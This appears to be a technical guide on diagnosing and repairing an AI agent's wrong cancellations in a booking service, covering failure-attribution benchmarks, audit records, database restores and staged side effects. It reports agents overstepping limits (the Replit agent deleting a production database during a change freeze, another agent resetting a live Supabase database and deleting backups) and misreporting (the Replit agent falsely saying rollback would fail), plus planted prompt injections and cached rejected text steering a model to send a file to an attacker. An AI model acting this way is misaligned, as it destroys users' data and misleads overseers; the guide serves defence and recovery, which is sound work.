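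They recommend recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the approval, and the state before and after. Ana's audit log has those four, but an approval field isn't enough. Every cancellation by her agent lists rule-12 as the approval, so an alert for cancellations that no person approved would fire every time. An alert based on the missing-duplicate query would be far more selective. If the query had run after each commit, it would have flagged bookings 7, 15 and 22 at 10:02, before Ana's edits complicated the repair.

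### Finding the step that caused a failure

Ana's run is short enough to read in full. In longer runs, the visible failure can come many steps after the mistake.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failures in multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, with the later steps adjusted to match, would turn the failure into a success. In Ana's run, correcting either the script in call-2 or the list in call-3 would have saved the three bookings. The mistake in the script came first, so it is the decisive error.

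Three experts spent a combined 84.3 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best initial results from language models were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked recent models directly for the faulty step. The best score was 52.4% on short runs, which average 9 steps, and 39.3% on long runs, which average 29. The long-run scores differ by multiples of about 3.6 percentage points, which suggests only 28 test cases, so small differences between those scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

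A better review method can help as much as a newer model. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model link each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, mark suspicious steps, and trace where each error came from and what it affected. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of films, a second agent leaves out one film when comparing two rankings, and the final answer repeats the wrong count. The links connect the wrong count to the second agent's comparison.

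| Method on Who&When | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 reads the whole run at once | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA's advantage is large for finding the exact step but small for getting within three steps of it. A reviewer who will read the surrounding steps anyway gets most of the benefit from a single pass through a long log. Ana's run has only a handful of tool calls, so getting within three steps is no help there.

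Deng and colleagues report 80.3% accuracy at identifying the exact step where the error occurred, on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The benchmark's designers planted the errors, which may make them easier to find than natural ones.

With error rates like these, the reviewer should treat a model's diagnosis as a lead to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test or the environment before blaming an agent. In Ana's case, the reviewer should check that the booking tool returned the right dates in call-1, then run the same script on the same rows. If the script selects the same twelve bookings, it is at fault.

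The book's design also stores the automated proposal separately from the finding a person signs, and allows a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes. The best of the four automated judges in the book reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76 against human labels for the type of fault.

### The state-transfer audit study

A run can go wrong between tool calls, when the harness moves information from one place to another. Shah and Kathrotia list eight kinds of transfer where this can happen.

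| Transfer | What the harness does | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Puts a tool result or web page in the prompt | The text contains a planted instruction |
| Context assembly | Loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Nothing enforces a security rule in the text |
| Compaction | Shortens old messages | A user's constraint disappears |
| Memory write | Saves information for later runs | It saves planted text as a fact |
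| Consolidation | Merges memories | A claim loses the limits its source put on it |
| Action | Changes something outside the prompt | The agent does something nobody authorised |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state | The model server keeps text from the abandoned attempt |
| Delegation | Gives a task to another agent | That agent gets permissions its parent lacks |

The 120 faulty runs in the test described earlier covered six types of fault, with 20 runs for each:

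- planted instructions with forged source labels
- constraints lost in compaction
- memories that gained authority when merged
- approvals reused after a rollback
- rollbacks that left old state on the model server
- delegated agents that broke permission or data-handling rules

The 120 harmless runs contained approved privileged actions, compactions and clean rollbacks, so a method that flagged every unusual event would have raised many false alarms.

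| Records | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checked without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard tracing used OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring software. It kept no lasting record of approvals, so it flagged privileged actions in harmless runs even when they had been approved. Missing approval records also caused false alarms in the replay study.

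Shah and Kathrotia then removed parts of the full record and measured how often it still led to the correct step. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between each output and its inputs, to 65.0% without the approval details and the links between saved states and the model server, and to 83.3% without the record of what each rewrite changed. An operator who can't add everything at once should therefore start with the input links. In Ana's session log, that means storing which tool results each script received.

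Creating these records adds little delay. Compaction takes the longest to record because the software compares identifiers before and after. A run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte of storage. However, the times given earlier cover only checks that don't call a model. Raising detection from 91.7% to 98.3% required model checks to find constraints lost through paraphrasing, and Shah and Kathrotia haven't measured what those checks cost or how well they work on real failures.

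The 98.3% is an upper bound because the same people built both the faults and the logger. A log of tool calls also could not catch faults that leave no trace in those calls. The results with parts of the record removed are more useful because they show which fields mattered for identifying the right step.

Ana's case doesn't fit any of the six fault types. The agent read genuine data, lost no instruction and had permission to cancel bookings. Full transfer records would help a reviewer trace the twelve booking numbers back to the script, but no check would have raised an alarm, because none tests whether two bookings are really duplicates.

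### Timing a review with a planted mistake

A drill shows whether a reviewer can use the records under time pressure. On a test copy of the service, a colleague has the agent run a faulty script that cancels twelve bookings, three of them wrongly. The reviewer gets only the guest's complaint and their normal access. The colleague records how long the reviewer takes to:

1. find the log entry for the guest's booking
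2. list every wrong cancellation
3. identify the step that caused them
4. list the emails, payments and later edits that depend on them

The list in step 2 should contain exactly three bookings. If it contains all twelve, the reviewer has found the agent's run but not the mistake, and a repair based on that list would restore nine duplicates. Other rounds should include a cancellation that a support engineer made by hand and a complaint where the service worked correctly, because a reviewer who has only seen agent mistakes may blame the agent for everything. Past complaints are a good source of faults to plant, since invented ones may be too easy to find.

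Timing should start when the wrong change commits, not when the guest complains. In Ana's case, her own edits began after 18 minutes, and nobody knew there was a problem until 58 minutes had passed. If an alert takes half an hour to reach the reviewer, even a five-minute diagnosis comes too late to avoid a complicated repair. The alert also needs a control run with twelve correct cancellations, which shouldn't trigger it.

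In another round, the colleague hides the session log. The reviewer should still find the three bookings through the audit log but record the cause as unresolved. A reviewer who names a cause anyway is guessing, and the operator might fix the wrong part of the system.

The operator should run a separate drill for the approval screen. Test users review lists of proposed cancellations, with one wrong cancellation in an early list and another after about 50 lists. If they catch the early one and miss the later one, the service requests approval too often. The operator should then repeat the drill without the warning that no other booking has the same dates. If users catch just as few mistakes with the warning as without it, they aren't reading it, and the tool should block cancellations that trigger it until Ana confirms each one separately.

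## Restoring a user's database after a mistake

After the review, the support engineer needs to restore three wrongly cancelled bookings (7, 15 and 22) and preserve Ana's two later edits. The engineer can do this in three ways. A fourth, working on a branch, helps only if the service set up the branch before the agent started.

| Method | When it fits | What it does to Ana's data |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a soft-delete mark | The mistake only hid some rows | Brings back the three bookings, if someone supplies their numbers |
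| Inverse changes from the audit log | The mistake changed some rows, and later edits must survive | Repairs bookings 7 and 15 and stops at 22 |
| Restoring the database to a point in time | Whole tables are gone, or nobody has edited anything since | Brings back the three bookings and nine duplicates, and loses the phone correction and booking 41 |
| Working on a branch | The agent is about to make many changes | Lets Ana discard the cancellations before they reach her bookings |

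### Clearing a soft-delete mark

A soft delete only marks a row as deleted, so clearing the mark restores it. The delete tool in Osaurus works this way. A cancellation in Ana's service is similar, since it keeps the row and changes only its status.

Marking a booking as cancelled in the status column overwrites its old status, so nobody can tell from the row whether it had been confirmed or provisional. A separate column, such as `cancelled_at`, avoids this because it can be set and cleared without changing the status.

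The mark also doesn't record which cancellations were mistakes, so a button that restores everything cancelled today would bring back the nine duplicates and anything Ana had cancelled on purpose. Soft deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites a phone number or drops the whole table. It works best when someone soon notices that a particular row is missing.

Cancelling a booking also frees its dates, which is why Ana could add booking 41. The service could hold those dates for an hour after an agent cancels a booking. Ana would then have seen a warning when she tried to add booking 41 at 10:20. However, some flats would stay blocked for an hour after a correct cancellation.

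### Applying inverse changes from the audit log

An inverse change undoes the change recorded in one log entry. It restores the old values after an update, deletes the row after an insertion, and reinserts the old row after a deletion. If a run changed the same row several times, the program works backwards from the latest entry.

Entry 306 records the cancellation of booking 15, and its old values include the wrong phone number. Writing the whole old row back would erase Ana's correction, so the program should restore only the columns that the entry changed, in this case the status. The version number must go up as usual rather than return to its old value.

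The program may apply an inverse change only if both of these conditions hold:

- No later log entry changed the same columns in the same row.
- The restored row passes every check that the service would apply to a new one.

If either condition fails, a person has to decide.

| Booking | Later changes to its status | Checks on the restored row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | Pass | Confirmed again |
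| 15 | None, because entry 313 changed only the phone number | Pass | Confirmed again, with the correct phone number |
| 22 | None | Fail, because it overlaps booking 41 | Ana decides |

This query tests the first condition:

```sql
SELECT bad.row_key, later.seq
FROM audit_log AS bad
JOIN audit_log AS later
  ON later.table_name = bad.table_name
 AND later.row_key = bad.row_key AND later.seq > bad.seq
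WHERE bad.run_id = 'run-88' AND bad.tool_call_id = 'call-3'
  AND bad.table_name = 'bookings' AND bad.row_key IN (7, 15, 22)
  AND later.old_values ->> 'status' IS NOT later.new_values ->> 'status';
```

The query returns no rows. Comparing the current status with the one the agent wrote would be simpler but less reliable. Suppose Ana had noticed at 10:30 that booking 7 was missing and confirmed it again, and the guest had then phoned to cancel. The log would contain two later changes, but the status would be "cancelled", just as the agent left it, so the simpler test would restore a booking that the guest no longer wants.

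The engineer can now repair bookings 7 and 15 in one transaction:

```sql
BEGIN IMMEDIATE;
-- fill change_context with the engineer's details
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'confirmed', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 7 AND version = 2;
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'confirmed', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 15 AND version = 3;
-- check for overlapping dates, then empty change_context
COMMIT;
```

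If Ana edits booking 15 in the meantime, the version check stops the repair, and the program tests both conditions again. Otherwise, the repair adds entries 315 and 316 to the log and leaves the agent's entries unchanged. If the repair is wrong, the engineer can reverse it the same way.

The second condition is necessary for cases like booking 22, whose row nobody has changed since the cancellation. Both conflicting bookings are valid, so no general rule can settle the conflict. Ana needs to see both guests, their dates and what each has paid. She might keep one booking and move the other guest to another flat. Bookings 7 and 15 shouldn't have to wait for her decision.

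Neither condition catches plans based on the wrong data, so the engineer has to correct those using the review's list. Inverse changes also can't restore a guest's details once the service has destroyed the key to them.

### Restoring the whole database to a point in time

For a point-in-time restore, the operator keeps regular copies of the database and a continuous record of changes. To restore the database to its state at 10:01, a program loads the last copy made before then and replays the changes made between that copy and 10:01.

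| | At 11:00 | After a restore to 10:01 | What Ana needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings 7 and 15 | Cancelled | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Booking 22 | Cancelled | Confirmed | Her decision |
| Nine duplicates | Cancelled | Confirmed | Cancelled |
| Phone number in booking 15 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Booking 41 | Confirmed | Missing | Her decision |
| Log entries 301 to 314 | Present | Missing | Present |

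Restoring to a different time doesn't help, because every moment before 10:02:41 lacks Ana's edits and every moment after it includes the mistake. Running the restore at 10:10 would have been reasonable, because it would have lost only nine correct cancellations.

Ana's audit log is in the same database, so the restore would also remove the record of the mistake. The engineer should instead restore to a separate file and compare it with the live one. The two differ in the twelve cancelled bookings and booking 41. The engineer can copy the status of bookings 7 and 15 from the restored file into the live database as ordinary changes, which the triggers log. This gives the same repair as the inverse changes and also works if the log has a gap.

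When the live file is unusable, the restored file has to replace it. The operator should stop the agent, the booking screen and the relay first. Otherwise Ana could make edits that the swap erases, or the relay could resend emails that the restored outbox lists as pending. The operator then copies in any surviving log entries, records the restore in the log and runs any migration that the restored file missed.

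The restore also returns version numbers to their earlier values. Suppose an agent session read booking 15 at version 3 before the restore. The restored booking is at version 1, and two edits by Ana bring it to version 3 again. A write based on the session's outdated copy would now pass the version check. To prevent this, the operator should end every open session and raise all version numbers above the highest one used before the restore. New bookings also need booking numbers that were not used before the restore, or the next one might become a second booking 41.

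Separate databases confine the effects of the restore to Ana. If 10,000 landlords shared one database and each had made one edit since 10:01, restoring it in place would erase 10,000 edits to recover three bookings. The operator could avoid this by extracting only Ana's rows from a restored copy, but would first have to copy everyone's data. With a file per user, the other landlords keep working during the restore. Ana's data in shared stores, such as the analytics database, still needs updating.

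Database history is also kept for only a limited time. Replit, which sells a coding agent and hosts the apps it builds, keeps 7 days of history for production databases on its Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans. A guest who arrives to find his booking gone may have made it months earlier. The audit log is the better source in that case because it is kept longer.

### Working on a branch

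A branch is a separate version of the database that an agent can change without affecting the original. With copy-on-write storage, the branch and the original share their data until one of them changes, and only the changed parts take up extra space. Replit uses branches to preview old versions of an app. Neon, the database company that supplies them, says it can create a branch from the exact time of a checkpoint without copying all the data. The preview can then read and write without touching the production database. Ana's file is small enough that an ordinary copy would be sufficient.

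DoltHub's *Protecting against Rogue Agents* (2025) argues that agents' work needs branches, a feature of the database DoltHub sells. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announces a related service for Prisma, a tool that manages database structures. The service would copy the production database, try a migration on the copy and report any errors.

If the agent had worked on a branch, Ana's own bookings would have stayed confirmed while she looked at the proposed changes. Discarding the branch would have undone all twelve cancellations. Booking 41 couldn't have collided with booking 22 either, because the booking screen would have rejected new dates that overlapped booking 22.

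A branch doesn't protect Ana if she merges it without noticing the three mistakes. If she had corrected the phone number first, the merge would combine her new number with the agent's cancellation of booking 15 and report no conflict, because the two changes affect different columns. A merge that compares only rows and columns can also accept two new bookings for the same flat and dates, one from each side, so the service has to run its overlap check on the merged result before committing it.

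For twelve cancellations, the list of proposed changes described earlier is simpler than a branch. Branches are more useful when later steps depend on earlier ones, as when an agent reorganises a year of accounts across several tables. The longer a branch stays open, the more of Ana's edits it has to be merged with.

Some services take a snapshot after each change instead. In a demonstration by Neon, an app-building platform takes a snapshot of the production database after every prompt. It keeps the list of snapshots in a second database, so restoring the first doesn't erase the list. But restoring a snapshot loses later edits, like any other restore of the whole database.

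### When an agent destroys the database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a freeze on changes to production, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him a rollback wouldn't work.

The AI Incident Database reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so the accounts differ on how much work it took. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

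A false claim like this can cause further damage if the user gives up, or starts rebuilding while the recovery period runs out. Ana's service should get the list of available restore points from the backup system and show it to her directly, and nobody should ask the agent whether data is recoverable.

Users also need to know what a rollback restores. Replit's guide to data recovery says that returning to a checkpoint restores the app's files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the production database. But its guide to checkpoints says that Replit leaves the database unchanged during a rollback unless the user chooses to restore it. Someone relying on the wrong description could lose edits to the database or wrongly expect the rollback to repair it.

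AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a worse outcome, which a developer reported in July 2026. Claude Opus 5, working as a coding agent, reset a live database hosted by Supabase. The agent was repairing the database's structure and ran a Prisma command that needs a "shadow" database, a disposable copy for testing migrations. It gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database. Madden explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking.

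Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the reset affected all 22 tables. The developer lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, as well as users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the project's outdated migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and data stored elsewhere. The details of the agent's actions come from the developer's own posts. Madden doesn't name the model and has a new version of Prisma to promote, but he confirms that the tool behaves this way.

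That command would have destroyed any soft-delete marks and any log kept inside the database. Recovery from this kind of damage depends on copies that the agent's credentials can't delete. By Crane's account, PocketOS's backups were on the volume its agent deleted. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Alexey Grigorev's agent removed two websites and the snapshots he was counting on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore 2.5 years of records in about a day. Ana's service should keep its backups in a separate account that neither the harness nor the credential proxy can use.

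### What a database restore leaves behind

Restoring Ana's database leaves the agent's transcript unchanged, so it still contains her request to cancel duplicates, the faulty script and a message that the work is done. If the run continued, the model might find the restored bookings and cancel them again. Shah and Kathrotia recommend removing abandoned steps from the prompt and session history or marking them so that the harness can't reload them. Reviewers need the original steps, so Ana's service should mark them and begin a new run with a short note about the repair.

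The agent may also have saved a wrong conclusion in its long-term memory, such as "this guest often books twice by mistake". *ChronoMem* (2026) presents a system that takes a snapshot of the whole memory at every write and can return to an earlier one. On two benchmarks adapted to test rollback, it improved question answering and summaries by about 10 percentage points on average over the best alternative without such snapshots. *ChronoMem* also concludes that telling a model to disregard later memories doesn't work reliably. Like restoring the whole database, returning to an old snapshot also discards later changes that were correct. If Ana told the agent at 10:30 that she prefers emails in Spanish, returning to 10:01 would lose that preference.

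Restoring a database can make a used approval usable again. Suppose Ana approved a set of cancellations at 10:00, and the service recorded in her database that the agent used the approval at 10:02. A restore to 10:01 would erase that record, and the agent could use the approval a second time. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, studied a related failure in which agents retried a task or resumed after a crash. Each attempt received a new single-use token, so one approval led to several actions even though no token was used twice. Their remedy was to have the service that issues the tokens keep a lasting record of how often each approval had been used. In Ana's case, that record has to be stored outside the database that the operator restores.

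The server that runs the model may also keep part of a discarded run. It computes intermediate values for each token, a small piece of text, and can store them in a KV cache so that the next request doesn't have to compute them again. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tests what happens when an application deletes a rejected step from its transcript but keeps the cache.

Zhang and Yang tested an agent that was allowed to send a sensitive file only to a finance desk. A rejected step had contained an attacker's address in a document, a tool result or a user message. The application deleted that step and asked the model to deliver the file. They ran each case with the old cache and with one rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The text of the final request was identical both times.

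The model sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. When Zhang and Yang replaced the attacker's address in the cached text with neutral words of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared, which rules out the length of the cache as the cause. Rejected text that only named a recipient, without giving a command, still caused the failure in 7 of 21 cases.

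Three of the seven models produced 24 of the 25 failures, and three others produced none. The failure rate of 25 in 63 therefore depends heavily on the choice of models, all of which were fairly small and had public weights. The cause is still worth taking seriously because ordinary precautions didn't remove it. LangGraph, a common framework for agents, has a rollback function that correctly removed the rejected step from the transcript, but the failures continued. In 45 cases, telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced failures from 25 to 14.

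The problem arises only when an application continues a session with its old cache. Servers such as vLLM aren't affected because they reuse cached values only for text that appears in the new request. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave. Ana's service can avoid relying on those caches by starting a new session after a restore and sending the full prompt again. If a provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest also changing the beginning of the prompt so it can't match anything stored.

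There is little research on how well agents recover from such mistakes. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works on agents with lasting state, of which 269 deal with retrieving that state. Only 27 expose a mechanism for rolling back decisions that the state affected, and none reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it requires. The survey describes these counts as estimates, but it specifically searched for work on rollback, so the small number is unlikely to come from a lack of searching.

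### A timed restore drill

Grigorev now tests his restores regularly. An operator can do the same on a test copy of the service with two landlords. A colleague repeats the twelve cancellations and Ana's two edits, then gives an engineer the three wrong booking numbers and starts a timer. The engineer should be someone who didn't write the procedure. The correct result is:

- bookings 7 and 15 confirmed, with the correct phone number in booking 15
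- the nine duplicates still cancelled
- booking 41 confirmed, booking 22 cancelled, and a question to Ana about the two
- two new log entries, with the earlier ones unchanged

The colleague records when the two bookings are restored and when the question reaches Ana. The total time also includes the alert and the review, which are timed in a separate drill. In the example, the repair would have been finished before Ana added booking 41 if the total had been less than 17 minutes.

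In the second round, the colleague drops the bookings table and the audit log, and the engineer may use only copies stored elsewhere. The colleague measures how long the restore takes and finds the newest change that survived. If the last copy dates from 10:00, booking 41 and the phone correction are gone, and the service has to tell Ana which hour of changes is missing. Meanwhile, the second landlord edits her own bookings, and every edit should survive. Another round should start from the oldest backup that the operator promises to keep, because its structure will differ most from the one the current code uses.

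After the second round, the colleague tries to save a change from a session opened before the restore and to use an approval that the agent had already used. The service should refuse both. A new booking should get a number that no earlier booking had.

If the operator runs its own model, the colleague can also put a made-up email address in a run, roll that run back and ask the model where to send a report. The address shouldn't appear in the answer. The colleague then repeats the request with the discarded text included. If the model still doesn't use the address, the first result isn't evidence that the cache is clean, and the test needs text that is more likely to make the model use the address.

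## Handling actions that leave the system

Restoring bookings 7 and 15 repairs Ana's database, but it doesn't recall the emails that cancelled three real stays or recover the €180 refunded to the guest of booking 7. A rollback only restores old values in a file that the operator controls. The emails are in the guests' mailboxes, and the refund is in the payment provider's records.

Her service can stage such effects, holding them back until it has checked the whole task, or it can let them go and compensate for the wrong ones later. The choice depends on how completely each action can be undone.

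### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the agent has to undo the other steps, some of which are harder to undo than others.

| Class | In the trip | In Ana's service |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible: a second action restores the earlier position in full | A refundable hold on a flight | Closing dates on an outside travel site, if nobody tried to book them meanwhile |
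| Compensable: a second action offsets the first but leaves a cost or a trace | A hotel reservation with a cancellation fee | The €180 refund |
| Irreversible: nothing takes it back | The confirmation email | The 12 cancellation emails |

An action's class can change with time. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday belongs in the first row on Thursday and in the second on Saturday. The class can also depend on other people. For example, Ana can ask the guest to pay the €180 again but can't force him to.

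*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar division and requires the operator's policy to authorise every non-compensable action explicitly. Under that rule, a general permission to manage bookings wouldn't let Ana's agent email her guests. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the outside world, which an agent can restore only in part, from the agent's own context, which it can always restore by cutting text. However, Zhang and Yang's experiments showed that cutting text doesn't always restore the context in sessions that keep an old cache.

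### How Cordon stages a task

*Cordon*, the transaction system mentioned earlier for its outbox, treats a whole task as one transaction. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is normal on its own, but together they could post the key to the channel.

1. **Tentative local changes.** The agent's writes go to a separate view of the files. Its later reads use that view, and everyone else still sees the old files.
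2. **Staged effects.** The chat message goes into the outbox and stays there.
3. **Lineage.** Cordon gives each tool result an identifier and records which results went into which. The record links the log to the summary and the summary to the message, even if the summary no longer contains the key word for word.
4. **Validation.** Cordon checks all of this together against the user's current request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Another limits each approval to one object, action, destination and period.
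5. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to do, makes the local changes permanent and releases the effects. If the task fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the effects.

Cordon can make its local changes all at once, but it has to send messages one by one. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a message went out, Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it records the available information and leaves the case for audit or compensation. A command that stopped halfway also needs human attention, because Cordon can't determine how far it got.

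In Ana's run, the twelve cancellations would be tentative, and the emails and the refund would wait in the outbox. The lineage would lead from the booking rows through the faulty script to the twelve numbers. But Cordon has no rule about duplicate bookings, so validation would probably pass and everything would go out a moment later. The operator has to add the missing-duplicate check to validation.

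### Cordon's results on 45 risky workflows

Cordon's developers built their test set by combining nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk:

- writing to a sensitive file
- doing so through an ordinary-looking command
- sending a secret out
- using a command to send out something derived from a secret
- deleting many files at once

A plain agent committed the harmful effect in all 45 workflows, and Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. The developers also wrote adapters modelled on existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandbox rules and output filters. These stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage.

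The score of 45 out of 45 is weaker evidence than it looks. The developers chose risks that Cordon's rules describe, so the result mostly confirms that the software enforces its rules. The 45 cases contain only five kinds of risk, and a rule that catches one version of a risk will often catch the other eight. The adapters are the developers' own versions of rival defences, not the products themselves. Every experiment used the same model and commercial agent software.

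All 45 workflows contain a violation, so they can't be used to measure how often Cordon blocks harmless work. The developers tested that on two ordinary benchmarks. On τ-bench, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it was 100% in both cases. These results suggest that Cordon doesn't interfere with routine tasks, although the developers ran only part of each benchmark.

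The examples support staging better than the totals do. In one, a sandbox allows a cleanup command because it stays inside a folder that the agent may edit. Cordon has the full list of files that the command would delete before any of them are deleted. A defence that checks only the command doesn't have that list, however well its rules are written.

Cordon cut the average task time by 24.6% to 27.9%, excluding time spent waiting for approval, and token use by 23.6% to 28.4%. The time result is different when the waits are included.

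| Mode | Average task time, with approval waits | Tokens for all 45 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 25.55 s | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, every request approved | 31.35 s | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.64 s | 1.42 million |
| Cordon, some of each | 31.12 s | 1.45 million |

The developers attribute the savings to unsafe runs that ended early. There is no reason to end a harmless task early, so an operator shouldn't expect the same savings on ordinary work. The two sets of figures also imply that approvals took only 12 or 13 seconds per task in the mode that approved everything, whereas Ana was away from her screen for much longer.

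Cordon's rollback discarded local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds across 15 trials without any model calls. Restoring files with Git, a version-control program, took 11 to 22 milliseconds, and two of the three Git methods left a median of 73 differences behind. Work resumed correctly in all 15 trials with Cordon, compared with 12 for the best Git method. These results cover only local changes and don't apply to emails that have already been sent.

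### How Atomix decides when an effect may leave

Atomix also holds back irreversible effects, but it runs reversible and compensable ones immediately and undoes them if the task fails. It adds a rule for agents that work at the same time. If a second agent is moving booking 15 to new dates while the first is cancelling duplicates, the first agent's email could be wrong by the time it is sent.

Atomix numbers transactions in order. Say the date change is number 7 and the cancellation is number 8. For each resource, such as a booking, Atomix keeps a marker called a frontier, which shows how much of the earlier work on that resource has finished. The cancellation goes through four stages.

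1. **Run.** Atomix records which version of each booking the agent read. When the agent asks to send an email, it gets a reply that the email is queued.
2. **Seal.** The program that runs the agents declares the transaction complete, and Atomix rejects any later additions.
3. **Wait.** The transaction may commit only when frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that it read or would change, where e(T) is the transaction's number. The frontier for booking 15 reaches 8 only after transaction 7 has committed or aborted.
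4. **Settle.** If transaction 7 changed booking 15, transaction 8 aborts and starts again with the new dates. If nothing changed, Atomix releases the emails.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the email gate by making a workflow fail in five ways, such as a timeout or outdated data, 100 times each. None of these failed runs should have sent an email.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
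| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email labelled as the wrong class | 300 |

All of these methods also passed a control test in which 500 valid emails had to go out. Compensation let the email out every time for four of the five causes and never for the fifth, so the figure of 400 depends on which causes were tested and isn't a natural failure rate. It is clear without an experiment that compensation can't unsend an email. The last row is more useful because it shows that the protection depends on someone labelling each tool correctly.

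Two older methods also sent no wrong emails once someone had written code for the email tool. In one of them, Try-Confirm-Cancel, each tool reserves first and confirms later. Atomix needs about 17 lines of declarations per tool, compared with about 50 for Try-Confirm-Cancel. This difference matters much more to a company with a hundred tools than to one with three.

Atomix's advantage in recovering from faults is less clear. With faults in 30% of tool calls on τ-bench, 57% of tasks run with Atomix finished correctly and left nothing behind. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying achieved 53%, a statistical tie over 30 tasks, and the six other methods achieved at most 7%. The researchers implemented all the alternatives themselves.

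The frontiers also have to be accurate. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately advanced one too early, all 200 test transactions committed in the wrong order. Ana's service doesn't need frontiers while only one agent handles her bookings, because the version check already detects outdated data.

Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test, it accepted all 22 invalid transactions, then rejected all 22 when the researchers added a check before the commit. Ana's cancellations would have passed without such a check. Atomix also can't guarantee that either all twelve emails are sent or none are. If the mail service fails permanently after the seventh, Atomix stops and records which emails were sent.

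### Compensation, from sagas to Robust Agent Compensation

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative to long database transactions, which can slow other work severely. A saga splits the work into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating one. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, second and first. Other steps may already have used the intermediate results, so compensation doesn't always restore the exact earlier state. Engineers later applied the idea to business processes and web services, where one transaction can't cover several companies' systems.

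A programmer who writes a saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it works, so the compensating actions have to be identified another way. *POLAR* (2026) describes two earlier systems. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions when it plans the task, and STRATUS gives an "undo agent" a stack of the actions taken. *POLAR* objects that nobody can inspect the undo plan until after the task has run.

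*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves recovery out of the agent. RAC records each tool call in a persistent log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC rebuilds the sequence of completed calls and uses ordinary code to run a compensating action for each, in reverse order. It then adds a summary to the agent's context.

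RAC finds the compensating action in the developer's settings or in a label in the tool's description, such as one that pairs `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`. It asks a model only if neither specifies one. The inputs also have to match the original action, so cancelling a flight requires the confirmation number that the booking returned.

Perera and colleagues are wary of leaving these choices to a model because it can invent a compensating action, supply the wrong inputs, or undo things in the wrong order. Each failed retry also adds to the context, which makes a mistake more likely.

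These are sensible reasons, but the experiments hardly test them. In most runs, RAC itself used a model to find the pairs. On two tasks with failures the instructions hadn't mentioned, versions with handwritten pairs and model-chosen pairs each succeeded in all three runs.

In the hardest task, an agent must book flights for three people. The third booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and two agents without separate recovery software in none. RAC's results list 15 compensations, although the task needs only two. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, none of the four approaches succeeded in any of three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the approaches, but the failures show that recording every call didn't guarantee recovery.

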